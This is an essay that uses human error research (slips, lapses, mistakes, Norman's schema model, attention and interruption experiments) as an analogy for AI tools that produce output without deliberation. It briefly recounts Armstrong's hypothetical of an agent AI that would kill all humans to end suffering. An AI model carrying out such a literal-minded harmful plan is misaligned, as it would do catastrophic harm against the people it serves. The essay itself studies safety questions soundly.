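# Slips, lapses and automatic action in human error research as an analogy for tool AI

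## Slips, lapses, mistakes and the comparison with tool AI

Human error research is the study of how people who know their work get it wrong. Much of it comes from nuclear control rooms, cockpits and hospitals. Its best-known distinction is between actions that go wrong although the intention was sound, and actions that go as intended but follow a bad plan. Errors of the first kind tend to happen when someone performs a practised routine with little attention, and a second look or a written checklist sometimes catches them. By analogy, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces its output without weighing it first might let through harms that a more deliberate system would stop.

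*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter in *The Human Contribution* by the British psychologist James Reason, describes two prescribing errors. In one, a physician means to order 0.5 milligrams of a drug but writes 5 milligrams, which Reason classes as a slip. In the other, a physician adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble uses the wrong formula and correctly copies down the result, which Reason classes as a mistake. Either patient may receive too much of the drug, and nobody could tell from the patient's condition which kind of error had caused it.

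The two errors arose differently, so different checks might have caught them. The physician who wrote 5 instead of 0.5 knows what dose she meant, so she could catch the error by rereading the prescription. Rereading would not help the physician who used the wrong formula, because he wrote what he intended.

### Reason's three questions

Reason assigns these labels according to the intention behind an act. If the person did not intend to act at all, he calls the act involuntary rather than an error. If the person did intend to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve what the person wanted, the fault probably lies in the plan, and the error is a mistake.

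A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention. A lapse is a failure of memory in carrying out a sound intention, such as a forgotten step. Reason's hospital example is a nurse who gives a dose late. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), the US Institute of Medicine's report on patient safety, distinguishes the two by whether an observer can see the error. An observer can see someone turn the wrong knob but not fail to recall something. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a plan that cannot reach its goal or does harm. Including harm goes slightly beyond Reason's third question, which is only whether the person got the desired outcome. In medicine, a plan that does harm usually also fails to reach its goal, since a doctor's goal includes not injuring the patient.

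Luck does not determine whether an action is an error. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's later book *A Life in Error*, reports Reason's two examples. A pedestrian struck down by falling space debris has failed to cross the road but has made no error, and a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has not played correctly.

The labels "slip", "lapse" and "mistake" do not rank errors by severity. Reason holds that the outcome depends mostly on the circumstances. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster feels a little foolish, while an operator's slip with a control at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 became a necessary part of the chain of events that destroyed the reactor. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. It hit a low railway bridge, and the collision sheared off the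 top deck and killed six people. The driver told the inquest that he had not had in mind which bus he was driving. Kohn and colleagues warn health workers not to take "slip" to mean "minor", because patients can die from slips as well as from mistakes.

Chernobyl also led Reason to distinguish violations, or deliberate rule-breaking, from errors. According to Darby, the slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then knowingly continued their test in breach of the safety procedures. Reminding people to pay attention would do little to prevent violations, because they are not caused by inattention.

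### Three levels of performance

The three questions sort errors by type but don't explain what goes on in the person's head at the time. To explain that, Reason drew on the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. Rasmussen had earlier designed the control room of a Danish reactor and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a blog post about his account of how operators process information. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) divides skilled human performance into three levels.

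At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and then carries it out smoothly without conscious control, as in handwriting or riding a bicycle. People usually cannot describe how they control the action or what information they use. Psychologists call this automatic processing, which is practised, needs little attention and is hard to stop once triggered. Controlled processing, by contrast, is slow and effortful, depends on attention, and can depart from habit.

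Reason's interest in error began with a failure at the skill-based level. One afternoon in the early 1970s, he was about to spoon tea leaves into a pot when his cat began howling for food. He opened a tin and spooned the cat food into the teapot. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits he carried out in a familiar kitchen while thinking of something else, and the noise took his attention as he was moving the spoon. He would have immediately rejected the idea of putting cat food in the teapot if he had consciously considered it.

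The rule-based level covers familiar situations in which a person combines routines by following a stored rule or procedure. The rule may come from experience, a colleague's instructions, or earlier problem-solving. People can generally report the rules they use, but they often do not have the goal explicitly in mind because the situation itself triggers the rule. According to Rasmussen, a person who needs to correct course towards the goal while following a rule has to understand how the surroundings are responding. He treats that understanding as a separate activity that goes on at the same time, one level up, so following a rule does not in itself include this checking.

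When no rule fits, a person has to move up to the knowledge-based level. They state the goal, consider different plans, and test the plans' likely effects, either by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works. This move can be hard to make. Rasmussen quotes testimony to Congress from the operators of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. They had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure written with other accidents in mind, and they kept looking for a procedure that covered what was happening, but nobody had written one.

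In Rasmussen's account, a person may use all the levels at once. He concedes that the boundary between the skill and rule levels is indistinct, since it shifts with training and with how much attention the person is paying.

Reason's generic error-modelling system links these levels to his own error types. It places slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. A physician who applies the wrong formula makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor makes a knowledge-based mistake if he gives a patient with kidney disease the normal dose because he does not know that the disease calls for a lower one.

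King Saud University's *Human Error Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on the model, separates slips from mistakes by when they occur. Slips come before the person has noticed a problem, while rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes come afterwards, in the attempt to solve it. Reason therefore blames slips mainly on failures of monitoring, which means comparing what a person is doing with what they intended and signalling any difference. In skilled work, monitoring consists of occasional attentional checks on whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve its purpose. A slip can occur when a distracted person skips a check. It can also occur when a person checks too much, at a point where the routine would have been better left alone, and so loses their place and repeats or omits a step.

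One incident from the slides contains both a slip and a mistake. At the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in 1979, an operator who meant to close only pump discharge valves A and E made a slip and closed B and C as well, which shut off all natural circulation to the core area. The operators then made the mistake of assuming that the water level in the outer ring of the vessel, about 160 inches, was also the level around the fuel. The two levels usually match, but with the valves shut, the water stood only 56 inches above the fuel. A low-level alarm sounded three minutes into the event and kept sounding, yet the operators did not discover the error for half an hour.

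The misread water level is hard to classify under the theory, and the slides list it as both a slip and a mistake. It was a mistake because the operators had misjudged the state of the plant. But they misjudged it by applying a rule that had always worked and that came to mind as easily as a habit. Reason's medical example is a general practitioner who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to spot meningitis. So automatic processing produces slips and also many of the wrong diagnoses from which people then reason quite carefully.

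Slow thought is also prone to error in this scheme. People make far more errors in total at the skill-based and rule-based levels than at the knowledge-based level, but at a much lower rate per opportunity. This comparison somewhat favours routine action, because the knowledge-based level gets all the novel problems. Slips are also easier to notice than mistakes. Reason observes that mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, and that even after somebody has pointed one out, people may dispute whether it was a mistake.

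*State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, describes the models of Rasmussen and Reason as part of the basic education of people in safety-critical industries. Researchers have moved much of their attention from the individual to the surrounding system, but the vocabulary of slips and mistakes is still in use.

### What a tool AI is

The term tool AI comes from a disagreement about AI safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, which was concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such a machine would be an agent. He thought it could just as well be a tool, and that a tool would be far safer. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where his post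 appeared, credits him with coining the term.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings and look again, or ignore it. In his general version of the contrast, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well.

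He believed that programmers could nearly always separate calculating a result from acting on it, and so choose what happened after the calculation. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers as a contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally have displayed its leading answers with a score beside each.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong restated the idea with the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans or cure all diseases. An agent would carry out the killing, while a tool would list both plans and people would pick the cure. Armstrong doubted that real cases would be so clear-cut, and he and others disputed how much safer the tool design would be.

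In current terms, a tool AI returns information or a plan for a person to use and does not itself act on the world, while an agent takes actions itself to carry out a task. A chatbot that drafts an email is working as a tool, but the same model is working as an agent if it can access the mail account and send the email itself. Developers' own descriptions of agents fit this distinction fairly well. *Mind the Gap* (2026) draws a common definition from the technical documentation of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Under that definition, an agent plans and executes multi-step actions towards set goals, using tools and other software, with minimal human intervention. Everyday usage is looser. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes how people now apply "agentic AI" to everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows.

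The distinction between tool and agent depends on who acts. We need two more terms to describe how much weighing happens beforehand. Deliberation means weighing an output or action and its consequences before committing to it, in a way that can change the result. A harm check is any step, inside or outside a system, that can stop an output or action because of the harm it would do.

Deliberation can serve as a check for harm, but so can a pharmacist or a crude filter that blocks certain words. In Armstrong's example, the person reading the list is the check. A system can also weigh its options at length without checking for harm. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, compares many routes before it displays one, but it compares them on distance and traffic. The comparison with human slips therefore applies to a narrower class of tools than Karnofsky's, those that return an output immediately,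 such as a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) answering without reasoning first.

### The analogy as an argument

Set out in steps, the comparison runs like this:

1. Competent people do harm that they would have rejected on reflection, because automatic routines run unchecked.
2. Attention and checklists catch such errors.
3. A tool AI without deliberation resembles an automatic routine.
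4. So a tool AI without deliberation will pass harms that a deliberating system would catch.

Premise 1 is about people, and accident inquiries, diaries of everyday errors and interviews all provide evidence on it. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an interview study with nursing staff, used Reason's types to classify the errors that nurses described. Sixteen involved slips or lapses, thirteen of them slips. There were also four knowledge-based mistakes, one rule-based mistake and one violation. One nurse with more than five years' experience gave a patient co-codamol, which combines codeine with paracetamol, instead of codeine alone. The patient had been on co-codamol since admission and had only just switched. The nurse was busy, saw the word codeine, and gave the usual drug.

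This is almost the case described in premise 1. The nurse had the right information and would presumably have put the co-codamol back after a moment's thought. Nobody had properly explained to another nurse in the study, who was newly qualified, how to spread "when required" doses over 24 hours. That nurse was working from a wrong idea, and reflection would have led back to it. Nurses can only report the errors they notice, and mistakes are harder to notice than slips, so the real proportion of mistakes may well be higher than in these counts.

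The useful evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments that distract or interrupt people and record which errors they catch, and from comparisons of flight crews or surgical teams working with and without checklists. In each case it matters which things the check compares, because a checklist, for example, contains only the steps that somebody thought to write down.

Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines. Part of the case for it has to be theoretical, comparing the psychological model with an AI system to see which parts have a counterpart. Experiments can also test whether language models make habit-like errors, such as giving the familiar answer to a question in which one crucial detail has been changed. The experienced nurse gave co-codamol despite having the information that ruled it out. The premise depends largely on whether a model that produces a harmful output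 likewise contains the information that would have ruled that output out.

Researchers can test the conclusion directly, whether or not the analogy holds. They can run the same model with and without written reasoning before its answer and compare the number of harmful outputs. They can also ask a model whether an action would do harm, then see whether it takes that action when a task calls for it. Incidents with deployed systems are weaker evidence because incident reports show which harms occurred, but seldom show whether a more deliberate system would have prevented them.

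## Collections of everyday slips and the theory built on them

People make slips when they are thinking about something else, so slips are hard to produce on demand, and much of the early evidence came from asking people to write them down. In the 1970s Reason had volunteers keep diaries of their slips, and Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, collected his own. Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) drew on roughly 1,000 incidents. He had collected 200 of them himself, and the rest came from Reason and from a book on pilot error, official accident reports and an older collection of pilots' errors. His rule was to analyse a slip only if the person who made it, or someone watching, had recorded it immediately, though some of the borrowed material did not meet that standard. He also tried to find out what the person had been thinking and how they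 had discovered the slip.

Most of the everyday slips did no harm, but they are relevant to premise 1 of the analogy because they show how a person can carry out a routine against their own wishes.

### Habits in the wrong place

According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are what Reason calls strong habit intrusions. Norman calls them capture errors, in which a stronger habit takes over from a similar intended action. In Norman's collection, someone who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went on from ten to jack, queen and king. In Reason's collection, someone going to get the car out stopped in the back porch and put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket.

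In a capture error, a person performs a complete, well-organised sequence of actions that belongs to some other activity. Reason found that the person had usually done this other activity often and recently, and that it involved similar places, movements and objects to the intended one. Such slips happen most during practised tasks and in familiar surroundings that seldom change, such as kitchens, bathrooms and offices. Reason regards absent-mindedness as a side effect of skill. A beginner has to think about every step and so has no routine that could run without attention.

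A change often causes the slip. The person may have decided to depart from a routine, or new circumstances may require adjusting it, as when the Welsh bus driver took a double-decker along his single-decker route. On any other day the same inattention would have done no harm and gone unnoticed. Reason adds two other situations. People may wander into a familiar room with no clear purpose and do what they usually do there, such as brushing their teeth. Or a new place may resemble a familiar one, as when a person leaving a library approached the turnstile and pulled out a wallet as if to pay, despite knowing there was nothing to pay.

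### Forgotten intentions in the cockpit

Pilots in the United States can report incidents in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 of these reports, a random fifth of those from airline operations in 2001. They found 75 in which a pilot's memory failed. In 74 of these, the pilots forgot to do something they meant to do, and in the other, the crew recalled another aircraft's clearance instead of their own.

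Nowinski and colleagues attributed 14 of the 74 to habit capture. One crew accepted a change to their flight plan but kept following airway J174, which they flew three or four times a week. The researchers suspect the pilots would have described the new plan correctly if someone had asked them.

The largest group, 27 reports, involved a missing reminder. In 13 reports a crew landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to switch their radio to the control tower. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to switch at once, and they do. In the examples the researchers quote, the controller told the crew to switch at a later point on the approach, and nothing there was striking enough to remind them. In another 19 reports, pilots forgot to keep watching for the right moment to act. In the last 14, the pilots had probably never fixed the intention firmly in mind. One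 such crew changed runways while taxiing and took off with the heading still set for the old one.

Many of these pilots left something out, whereas Reason put cat food in a teapot, but the explanations are related. In a practised sequence, each step prompts the next, and crews come to rely on those prompts. When a controller moves a step to an unusual place, the prompt no longer comes at the right time.

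The master's thesis *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) used the same reporting system to compare types of error in 245 airline incidents. It counted 101 lapses, 94 mistakes and 49 slips. Inattention contributed to 89 per cent of the lapses and 80 per cent of the slips, but only 39 per cent of the mistakes. Interruptions, for example by a flight attendant, contributed to 20 lapses and no slips. These figures fit the view that slips and lapses are mainly failures of attention, but they partly reflect the pilots' own diagnosis, since the pilots wrote the accounts.

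### Norman's model of action

Norman needed a theory that could explain why people do something orderly but wrong. His basic unit is the schema, a stored routine for an action. A parent schema covers a large action, such as driving home, and has child schemas for the parts, such as braking, keeping to a speed and following the route. Norman treats an intention as the parent schema at the top. In his model, an action unfolds in four steps:

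1. The person forms an intention, which activates the top parent schema.
2. The parent schema activates the child schemas for the parts of the action. Many schemas are active at once, because long actions have many parts and people often do several things at a time.
3. Each active schema has trigger conditions, which are the circumstances in which it should run. For the braking schema, these might include a car slowing down ahead.
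4. A schema runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough.

A schema can run on a poor match if it is very active, but it needs a close match if it is only weakly active. In a practised skill, the person only has to specify the top level, and the rest runs largely by itself except at a few critical choice points. This lets people talk or listen to the radio while driving, but it also lets the wrong schema run unnoticed.

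Norman sorts slips by whether the fault lies in forming the intention, in activating the schemas or in triggering them.

| Source of the slip | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode error: the person misreads the situation | Someone answers the office phone by bellowing "Come in" |
| | Description error: the person specifies the act too loosely | Someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup |
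| Activation | Capture error: a stronger habit takes over | Someone goes to the bedroom to dress for dinner, undresses and gets into bed |
| | Data-driven activation: something in the surroundings sets off an action | A man who wants to tell a secretary a room number dials the room number |
| | Associative activation: one idea brings up another | A speaker thinking of the Palomar observatory says "Lick", the name of one near his old home |
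| | Loss of activation: the intention fades | Someone stands staring into the refrigerator, wondering why |
| Triggering | False triggering: an active schema runs at the wrong moment | A runner who is counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |
| | Failure to trigger: an active schema never runs | Someone thinks of asking for more coffee, never says so, and later complains that there is none |

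Mode errors are the hardest to classify. In a mode error, a person misreads the situation and does something that would be right in a different one. Norman found most of his examples among computer users. In one experimental text editor, a person who typed the word "edit" without realising that the system was waiting for a command would destroy the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. That person did what they meant to do, so the error looks rather like a mistake. Norman counts it as a slip, but his theory excludes other failures in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, so it does not cover most of what Reason calls mistakes.

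### The fish shop in numbers

Norman gives the example of driving home from the university on a day when he wants to stop at a fish shop. The two routes are almost identical, so he treats the trip as the usual drive home with one deviation, for which he must set up a new schema. That schema must run at a particular point on the road. If it is not active enough when he gets there, he follows the usual route and arrives home without fish.

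Norman gives no numbers, but some invented ones show when the habit wins. Suppose that a schema's strength at the junction is its activation plus a value for how well the junction matches its trigger conditions, and that the stronger schema decides which way the driver turns. The home route has a steady activation of 0.6, because the driver takes it every day. The junction matches it well, which adds 0.3. The detour starts at 0.8, because the driver has just decided on it, but it loses 0.03 for every minute the driver spends thinking about other things. The junction adds only 0.2 to the detour, because the driver seldom turns off there. After t minutes the strengths are:

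- home route: 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9
- fish shop: (0.8 − 0.03t) + 0.2 = 1.0 − 0.03t

The two are equal after about three minutes and twenty seconds. If the junction is two minutes from the university, the detour is stronger, at 0.94 to 0.90, and the driver gets the fish. If the junction is twelve minutes away, the detour has fallen to 0.64 and the driver goes home. The driver has not changed their mind in either case, and could presumably have told a passenger about the fish at any time.

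A good reminder can reverse the result. If the driver had linked the detour to a petrol station just before the junction, making the match 0.5 instead of 0.2, the detour would have reached 0.94 even after twelve minutes. Nowinski and colleagues similarly argue that a good cue for pilots is strongly linked to the particular intention and hard to miss when the pilot has to act. Some pilots put a checklist between the throttles to remind themselves of something they must do before take-off.

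### Attention as a bias on routines

The driver could also remember the fish by thinking about it at the right time. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) describe how this might work. In a process they call contention scheduling, active schemas compete, mostly by inhibiting each other, and a schema takes control without deliberate attention when its activation passes a threshold. A second mechanism, supervisory attention, can monitor what is going on and raise or lower the activation of particular schemas.

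Supervisory attention raises or lowers the activation of schemas, which still compete in the ordinary way, and does not itself select or run the action. In the fish-shop example, thinking about the fish when approaching the junction might add 0.4 to the detour, which would then win by 1.04 to 0.90. Or attention might take 0.3 off the home route, and the detour would win by 0.64 to 0.60. When the driver stops attending, the activation returns to its normal level.

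Attention only adds or removes activation, so a strong enough habit can override it. Attention must also be sustained to hold a habit back. One of the two psychologists, for example, had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but stopped concentrating for a moment and ate the cake.

A person who notices a slip may still be unable to stop it. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who planned to lock the door without putting the chain on, but put it on while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do. Norman and Shallice suggest that this may happen because a schema, once in control, keeps running until it reaches its goal, unless something actively switches it off or it lacks a resource it needs.

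They list five kinds of task that seem to need supervisory attention:

- planning and making decisions
- troubleshooting
- new or poorly learned actions
- actions that the person judges dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation.

The list includes danger, but only if the person has recognised it. The Welsh bus driver had no reason to concentrate on the railway bridge, because it posed no threat to the bus he had in mind. Something therefore has to direct supervisory attention to a harm first, so this attention does not serve as a general check for harm.

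Deliberate control is slow, takes actions one at a time, and makes a practised movement less smooth and less responsive to the surroundings. Norman and Shallice think the gain in judgement usually outweighs these drawbacks when a routine is likely to go wrong.

Slips alone are weak support for this account, since Norman and Shallice developed it partly to explain them. Patients with frontal lobe damage offer a more independent test. Some keep sorting cards by an old rule after the experimenter has told them it is wrong, yet such patients are also unusually easy to distract. Norman and Shallice argue that losing supervisory attention would cause both problems. Without it, the patient cannot stop a schema that is much stronger than the others, and keeps switching between schemas when several are about equally strong.

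### Falling back on the familiar

Reason's general rule is that when something needed for correct performance is missing, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. The missing element may be attention, a memory, knowledge or a clear signal, and Reason calls all these cases under-specification.

In Norman's terms, the intended schema is weak or incomplete, so the strongest schema that fits the situation takes over. The rule also covers errors of perception. A train driver who has always met a green signal at a certain point may see a red one there as green. It covers some mistakes too, such as the general practitioner's missed case of meningitis.

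People can fall back on a familiar answer and miss the detail that rules it out, even when they are paying attention. Reason describes a children's game in which one player asks questions with the answers "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", then asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people say "yolk". They are listening to the question, but "yolk" rhymes with the earlier answers and is closely associated with "egg", while the correct word, "albumin", is rare.

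Reason considers the default sensible when someone has to guess, because the usual response has generally worked before. But his rule is hard to test with diaries. Almost any wrong action will be familiar from somewhere, and people judge how familiar it is after they have made the slip. People also spend much of the day on routine tasks in kitchens and offices, so they would record many slips there even if their error rate were no higher than elsewhere. To test the rule properly, a researcher has to establish a habit in the laboratory and then count how often it intrudes.

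### How people notice a slip

Norman gives two conditions for noticing a slip. A monitor must compare the action with the intention, and the two must differ in a way the monitor can detect.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people hold intentions and carry out actions at different levels of detail. Someone who intends to drive home will at some point move one hand up and the other down on the steering wheel, but those movements don't show whether the car is heading home. Norman concludes that there must be many monitors, each comparing intention and action at its own level.

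He illustrates this with the driver of a van who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request, still saying "window", for several rounds. In Norman's view, the driver was monitoring only the word's pronunciation, which was correct, and so didn't notice the error.

Omissions can be hard to detect because if a person forgets both an action and the intention behind it, neither they nor an onlooker has much evidence that anything was missed. The pilots who landed without clearance usually found out just after landing, when they went to change the radio to the ground controller, as they always did at that point, and saw that they had never left the approach frequency.

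*Detection of Everyday Errors* describes nearly 600 slips and mistakes that the psychologist Abigail Sellen collected from diaries. According to Alexander, Sellen asked 75 people to record their errors and how they discovered them. They noticed about 40 per cent of the errors from the results and only 11 per cent from the action itself. Another person had to point out 16 per cent, and in 8 per cent a physical obstacle stopped the person from going on. Sellen excluded lapses because she thought people detect them by a different process. Detecting an error from its result is good enough when someone has poured orange juice into a coffee cup, but for more dangerous errors, detection may come too late to prevent serious harm.

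In the aviation reports Alexander studied, air traffic controllers caught 118 of the 224 errors where she could tell who noticed them. The pilot who made the error caught 54, the other crew member 42 and other ground staff 10. The controllers' share is probably too high. Pilots often file a report to gain immunity for a violation that a controller has already seen, and errors that pilots correct quickly may never reach the database.

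Controllers do have one advantage, because they issue the instructions and so know independently what the pilot should be doing. A pilot who mishears an altitude and flies to it is doing what they intended. As Alexander points out, the pilot cannot detect that error alone, but the controller can.

Alexander also looked at what alerted the crew to the 120 errors caught inside the cockpit. Routine checks caught the most, 37. In 27 cases the crew noticed the result of an action, and in 18 they checked because they suspected something. The aircraft's behaviour alerted them in 17 cases and an alarm in 16, while in 5 a system refused to accept the action. Routine checks were especially useful for omissions, catching 19 of 38. A pilot who has forgotten a step has no action to follow up and no reason to be suspicious, so much of the case for checklists is that they prompt a check anyway.

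### What the collections leave out

People can only write down the slips they notice. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer watched nine nurses give out medicines and recorded 93 errors. The nurses noticed none of them, so diaries of their own errors would have missed all 93. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, but only 36 reports were filed.

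More than a third of the 93 errors were omissions, the hardest type to notice. Capture errors are far more memorable, because the person ends up, for example, in bed at dinner time or in the porch wearing gardening clothes. Reason's figure of 40 per cent may therefore overstate the share of capture errors among all slips and lapses. Norman gives no percentages for his collection because he thinks they would mislead. Observers choose what to record, and he was trying to gather examples of every kind of error and did not count them all.

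Workplace reports can instead undercount slips. Pilots usually correct slips before anything reportable happens, which may be why Alexander found only 49. In the mental health hospital interviews, by contrast, slips were the most common kind of error. These proportions reflect how the errors were collected at least as much as how often people make each kind.

Some studies avoid the problem by recording every error, whether or not the person notices it. In one that Alexander summarises, Allwood (1984) had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistical problems. They caught 87 per cent of their execution errors but only 52 per cent of their method errors. This supports Reason's claim that slips are easier to notice than mistakes, although people working on paper can see each step, unlike a busy nurse.

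The categories also overlap. Norman concedes that the person who bellowed "Come in" at the telephone may have made a capture error, and that starting a car whose engine is already running could be a repeated step or a mode error. Nowinski and colleagues say that many of their reports fitted more than one category, so they assigned each to the factor that seemed to matter most. Another reader might have counted more or fewer than 14 habit captures. The collections are good evidence that each form of slip exists and fairly good evidence about the conditions that lead to it, but they cannot show how common each form is.

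### The hindsight objection

Some researchers object to the category of human error itself. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that "human error" is a label people apply after they know how things turned out. They cite the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel to support the view that, for scientists, there is no such thing as human error.

Their main evidence is that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. In a 1991 study by Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists more often rated identical care as substandard when the patient had done badly. Other experiments found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, even when warned about this bias. An investigator who starts from a crash may therefore see an obvious error where the crew saw several plausible readings of an unclear situation.

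Comparing what people did with the official procedure does not solve the problem. Woods and colleagues describe a simulator study in which crews set off with a broken fuel gauge and, unknown to them, too little fuel in one tank. The researchers expected the standard procedure to lead to the loss of an engine, and for most crews it did. One flight engineer did not trust the tank and used a non-standard arrangement, which avoided losing the engine. He had departed from procedure, but it would be odd to call that an error. If his arrangement had gone wrong, an investigator might well have called it one.

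This objection is strongest against mistakes, where someone has to decide what a good plan would have been, and weaker against slips. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, follows the usual definition of an action slip as a failure to carry out one's own intention. We can therefore identify a slip by comparing the action with what the person meant to do at the time, without knowing the outcome. For example, the man who dialled a room number had made a slip whether or not anyone answered.

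Slips also take predictable forms, which they would not do if they were only a product of hindsight. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a large proportion of cases happened at relatively few signals, so different drivers were making the same error in the same places. Reason takes this as a sign that the placing and visibility of those signals were more to blame than careless drivers. Woods and colleagues accept that "lawful factors govern the types of erroneous actions" to expect. They say their book largely leaves out slips because Norman, Reason and others had already covered them at length.

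Hindsight remains a problem when researchers infer an intention from a report. Nowinski and colleagues say that the crews who landed without clearance "certainly" meant to get it. That is very likely true, but they inferred it already knowing what happened next.

It is also a problem for premise 1 of the analogy, which refers to harm that people would have rejected on reflection. To save the six people who died under the railway bridge, the driver would have had to think specifically about the height of his bus, on a road where he had never needed to before. After the deaths, it is easy to say that a moment's thought would have saved them.

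## Laboratory experiments on attention, interruption and error

Laboratory experiments provide the most direct human evidence on premise 2 of the analogy, that attention and checklists catch automatic errors. Diaries and incident reports can't show that attention would have prevented an error, because nobody can repeat the bus driver's morning with him paying attention. In a laboratory, researchers can come close to this by giving people a habit, changing the task or distracting them at a chosen moment, and counting every error, including those that people don't notice.

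### Building a habit and reversing it

The American psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin used letters and digits to train habits. In their task, a person memorises up to four characters, then watches 20 frames in quick succession, each containing up to four characters, and responds on seeing a memorised one. With consistent practice, a target never appears as a distractor, as when someone always looks for digits among consonants. With varied practice, the same consonant can be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

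*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) compares the results of varied and consistent practice. With varied practice, people did worse the more characters they had to remember and the more there were on the screen, as if they were comparing them one by one. With consistent practice, these numbers hardly mattered, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest one with varied practice. Shiffrin and Schneider called the first process controlled search and the second automatic detection.

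The experimenters then tried to undo this kind of habit. Four new volunteers looked for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, their detection rate rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. At first they rehearsed the target letters during each trial, but after about 600 trials they reported only glancing at them. After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two halves of the alphabet and told the volunteers. Detection fell well below its level at the start of training. The volunteers had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90 per cent, and after the swap they needed about 2,100.

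The habit persisted even though the volunteers knew about the change and were trying to follow it. People who had practised for roughly 20,000 trials had even more trouble when Shiffrin and Schneider swapped digits and consonants. On trials with two targets, they had been detecting both about 80 per cent of the time. After the swap this fell to about 20 per cent, and it recovered little, if at all, over nearly 1,600 trials. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference. If people cannot tell which of their habits will interfere, they will not know when to pay extra attention.

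However, the same people did much better when each frame was shown for 120 milliseconds instead of 60, apparently by deliberately searching for any digit (or any consonant) instead of the particular ones they had memorised.

In another experiment, four practised people searched two corners of a square and ignored the other two. They detected 84 per cent of targets, but only 62 per cent when a character from their old target set appeared in an ignored corner at the same moment as the real target. Their false alarm rate stayed at 4 per cent. The habit drew their attention without making them report targets that weren't there, so this was a milder failure than the capture errors in the diaries.

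One result may show that controlled processing acts as a check on automatic detection, and that checking one target can make people miss another. When targets and distractors looked very similar, people who had apparently learned to detect targets automatically were worse at spotting two different targets at once than two identical ones. Shiffrin and Schneider hypothesize that people stopped to check the first target they found and missed the other while doing so.

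### Interruptions of a few seconds

Errors in real routines are rare. In one coffee-making experiment, the error rate reached only 4 per cent even when interruptions came at the most disruptive moments. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick therefore devised a task for *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014) with seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each screen shows a letter and a digit, and each step involves a different question about them. At step U the person types "u" if a character is underlined or "i" if one is in italics, and at step R they indicate whether a character is red or yellow. No two steps use the same keys for their answers, so each keypress reveals which step the person thought they were on.

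The 300 students had to stop about every six steps to type a short code, then resume where they had left off. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds raised the rate of sequence errors on the next step from 1.8 to 5.8 per cent. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, raised it from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. The rate returned to normal by the second step after an interruption.

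The students lost their place, but when they chose the right step, they answered as accurately as before. Altmann and colleagues conclude that the interruption had broken the train of thought by which one step leads to the next, rather than reducing attention in general. Similarly, a late instruction to change radio frequency left some pilots without their usual prompt.

The students had a sheet with the rules for all seven steps beside the computer throughout, and presumably they could all recall the order of the steps by spelling "unravel". But neither the sheet nor the word showed which step they had just completed. A written procedure doesn't show this either, unless someone marks off the steps.

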